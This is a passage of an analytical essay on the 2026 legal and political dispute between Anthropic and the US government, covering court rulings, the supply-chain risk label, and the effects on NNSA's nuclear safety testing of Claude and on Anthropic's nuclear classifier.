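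These two measures covered different parts of the government. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the supply-chain label applied only to customers using Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Trump's ban covered NNSA, which belongs to another department, but on Amodei's reading the label did not.

Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This could have affected the weapons laboratories too, because some of the contractors that ran them also worked for the military. A Honeywell subsidiary ran Sandia, for example. In court a month later, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When the judge asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer said he didn't know.

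Anthropic sued on March 9. The complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, names the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the defendants, so the ban had reached the two civilian agencies with the most relevant nuclear knowledge. The company's lawyers cited the 2024 tests in a top-secret environment as evidence that the government had trusted Anthropic. They were using a safety test to argue that the company was loyal, although a company can cooperate fully with a test and still have a dangerous model.

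On March 26 Judge Rita Lin blocked both the ban and the label while the case continued. She sided with Anthropic again in August. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record for its actions as "slim". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the court considered the label unlawful retaliation.

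A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, finding by two votes to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority considered weighing the risks of new technology to be the defense secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

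Both rulings could be in force at the same time because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic under two different laws. Lin's case concerned one from 2011, and the appeals court's concerned one from 2018. Anthropic could therefore win in California and still have its models excluded from military systems. After the September ruling, the company said it was considering further review.

The appeals court's reasoning also matters for safeguards in general, because the judges treated a model's refusals as a possible security risk when the customer is the government. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A nuclear tester would count some of the same behaviour as a success. The judges were considering military uses, so their decision doesn't apply to a classifier that looks for people trying to build bombs.

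The dispute also disrupted the National Security Agency, which has a role in testing. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The agency belongs to the Pentagon, and Lin's March order had not dealt with the label under the 2018 law, which probably explains why the loss came after her ruling. Only three weeks before the loss, Trump had told the agency's director to decide which models have dangerous cyber abilities. Staff who lost Mythos 5 for their own work may have kept it for tests, but the agency lost practice with such a model at an odd time.

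The administration was divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the Pentagon was standing by its blacklisting of Anthropic despite remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick's department runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests Claude's safeguards.

### Livermore and NNSA after the ban

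Claude was available across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley, which does no weapons design, when the ban came, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Livermore soon told Anthropic that it was shutting Claude down. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem only that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

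Lin's March order took effect after a week and suspended the ban while the case went on. The Energy Department posted the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) on its website, so it presumably considered itself bound. But the order only restored the situation before the ban and did not require anyone to use Claude. Officials could still lawfully stop working with Anthropic, as long as this wasn't a way of carrying out the ban.

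There appears to be no public record of whether Livermore turned Claude back on, or of whether NNSA's tests stopped, continued or resumed.

The indirect evidence on whether the tests continued is weak. The Energy Department's website still listed such testing in May 2026, but that could refer to other companies' models. Anthropic's September system card had no nuclear section, which may be because the tests had ended or because of the company's new safety policy, which took effect three days before Trump's ban.

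Anthropic's head of public sector work testified that the company can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on a closed government system. If NNSA's copy was installed in a similar way, its staff could physically have kept questioning it for a while without Anthropic's help. They would have learned less each month, because Anthropic kept releasing stronger models and they could learn little about those from a 2025 copy.

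They would also have needed to decide whether a safety test counts as "use". Trump's order had no exception for testing, and asking Claude about warheads from a government computer is use in the ordinary sense. A cautious official would probably have stopped and waited for legal advice.

### What the safeguard still needs from NNSA

The nuclear classifier was in less immediate danger than the tests. It runs on Anthropic's computers and uses a list the company already has, so a ban on federal agencies using Claude would not switch it off. But it needs updating. If researchers published a new way of enriching uranium in 2027, NNSA would know which questions about it should cause concern. If the agency had stopped working with Anthropic, though, the classifier would still be using the warning signs from 2025. It would perform as well as before on the old test prompts, so nobody at Anthropic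 would see that anything was wrong.

Anthropic needs NNSA's continuing consent for the tests. Under government directives, NNSA is supposed to develop such testing, but no law requires it to test Claude in particular or requires Anthropic to take part, so either could leave at any time. In 2026, however, the break came from a president and a defense secretary who were angry about something else. NNSA had not publicly complained about Anthropic and had spent almost two years learning how to question its models.

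Anthropic's access to classified work also depended on the Pentagon, its opponent. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In March 2026 Anthropic said this clearance and those of its staff were still in place. If the Pentagon had withdrawn them, the company's cleared employees could no longer have discussed classified findings with the government, even if NNSA had wanted to continue. The facility clearance might not have been enough for nuclear secrets, since the Energy Department has its own rules for those.

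A company in this position has a reason to keep quiet about government policy. If only one agency can tell it whether its model would help build a bomb, it could lose that safety check, as well as sales, by quarrelling with the government in public. Anthropic did so anyway, but a company with less money for lawyers might stay quiet. Employees of several large AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

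Testing another developer's models can't replace testing Anthropic's. Shortly after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, and NNSA could perhaps have tested those instead. That would help protect the public from misuse of ChatGPT, but not from misuse of Claude, which stayed on sale throughout the dispute. If anything, a government that stops buying a model because it distrusts the developer has more reason to keep testing it.

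The simplest repair would be to separate safety testing from procurement. Trump could have exempted tests for catastrophic risk from his ban in one sentence, with almost no damage to his argument with Anthropic. A law would be more durable, since it could require NNSA to test the most capable models whether or not the government was buying them. According to Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, the White House was instead working with AI companies on secret safety measures in August, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. Such measures are quick to arrange, but they give a company little protection if it falls out of favour.

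### The security cost of close ties

The dispute was an argument for firmer links between AI companies and the nuclear agencies, but such links also create security problems. CSIS notes that both AI companies and weapons laboratories are attractive targets for foreign spies. The laboratories keep classified weapons work on closed networks but do much of the related research and support work on ordinary networks. If AI development moves onto those ordinary networks, a hacker trying to steal a company's model weights might also obtain information about nuclear work.

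American officials might also mistake the theft of an AI model for a threat to the nuclear stockpile. Suppose a foreign intelligence service broke into a shared system at Los Alamos to steal an unreleased model. Officials would see an intruder close to the computers that support the stockpile. Because they couldn't tell what the intruder wanted, they might respond much more forcefully than they would to commercial theft. CSIS thinks this prospect could deter some attackers but would make any attack that did happen more dangerous.

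Better defences at a laboratory don't solve this, because they encourage attackers to look for a weaker partner. The administration wants laboratories, universities and companies to exchange scientific data through a shared cloud, and every new member gives attackers another way in. CSIS recommends checking members' identities rigorously and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

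These drawbacks come mainly from using AI in the laboratories. Testing requires much less contact between AI companies and the laboratories. For NNSA's tests of Claude, a copy of the model went into a secure system, and only a summary and later a cleared list came out. Nobody had to connect Anthropic's network to a laboratory's or give the company weapons data for training. The main additional risks were that someone would steal the list from Anthropic or the model from the government's system, and NNSA and Amazon had long experience guarding such systems. A government worried about security could therefore make deep cuts to its research partnerships without giving up testing.

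### Secrets that begin inside a company

Officials hold the dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons and decide how much of it a company may see, but with some other dangers those roles could be reversed. If, during testing, a company's unreleased model found a mathematical weakness in cryptography that protects the internet, the company would hold that knowledge and decide whom to tell. Government experts could check the discovery only if the company came forward, and a company that the president had just tried to ban from government might hesitate.
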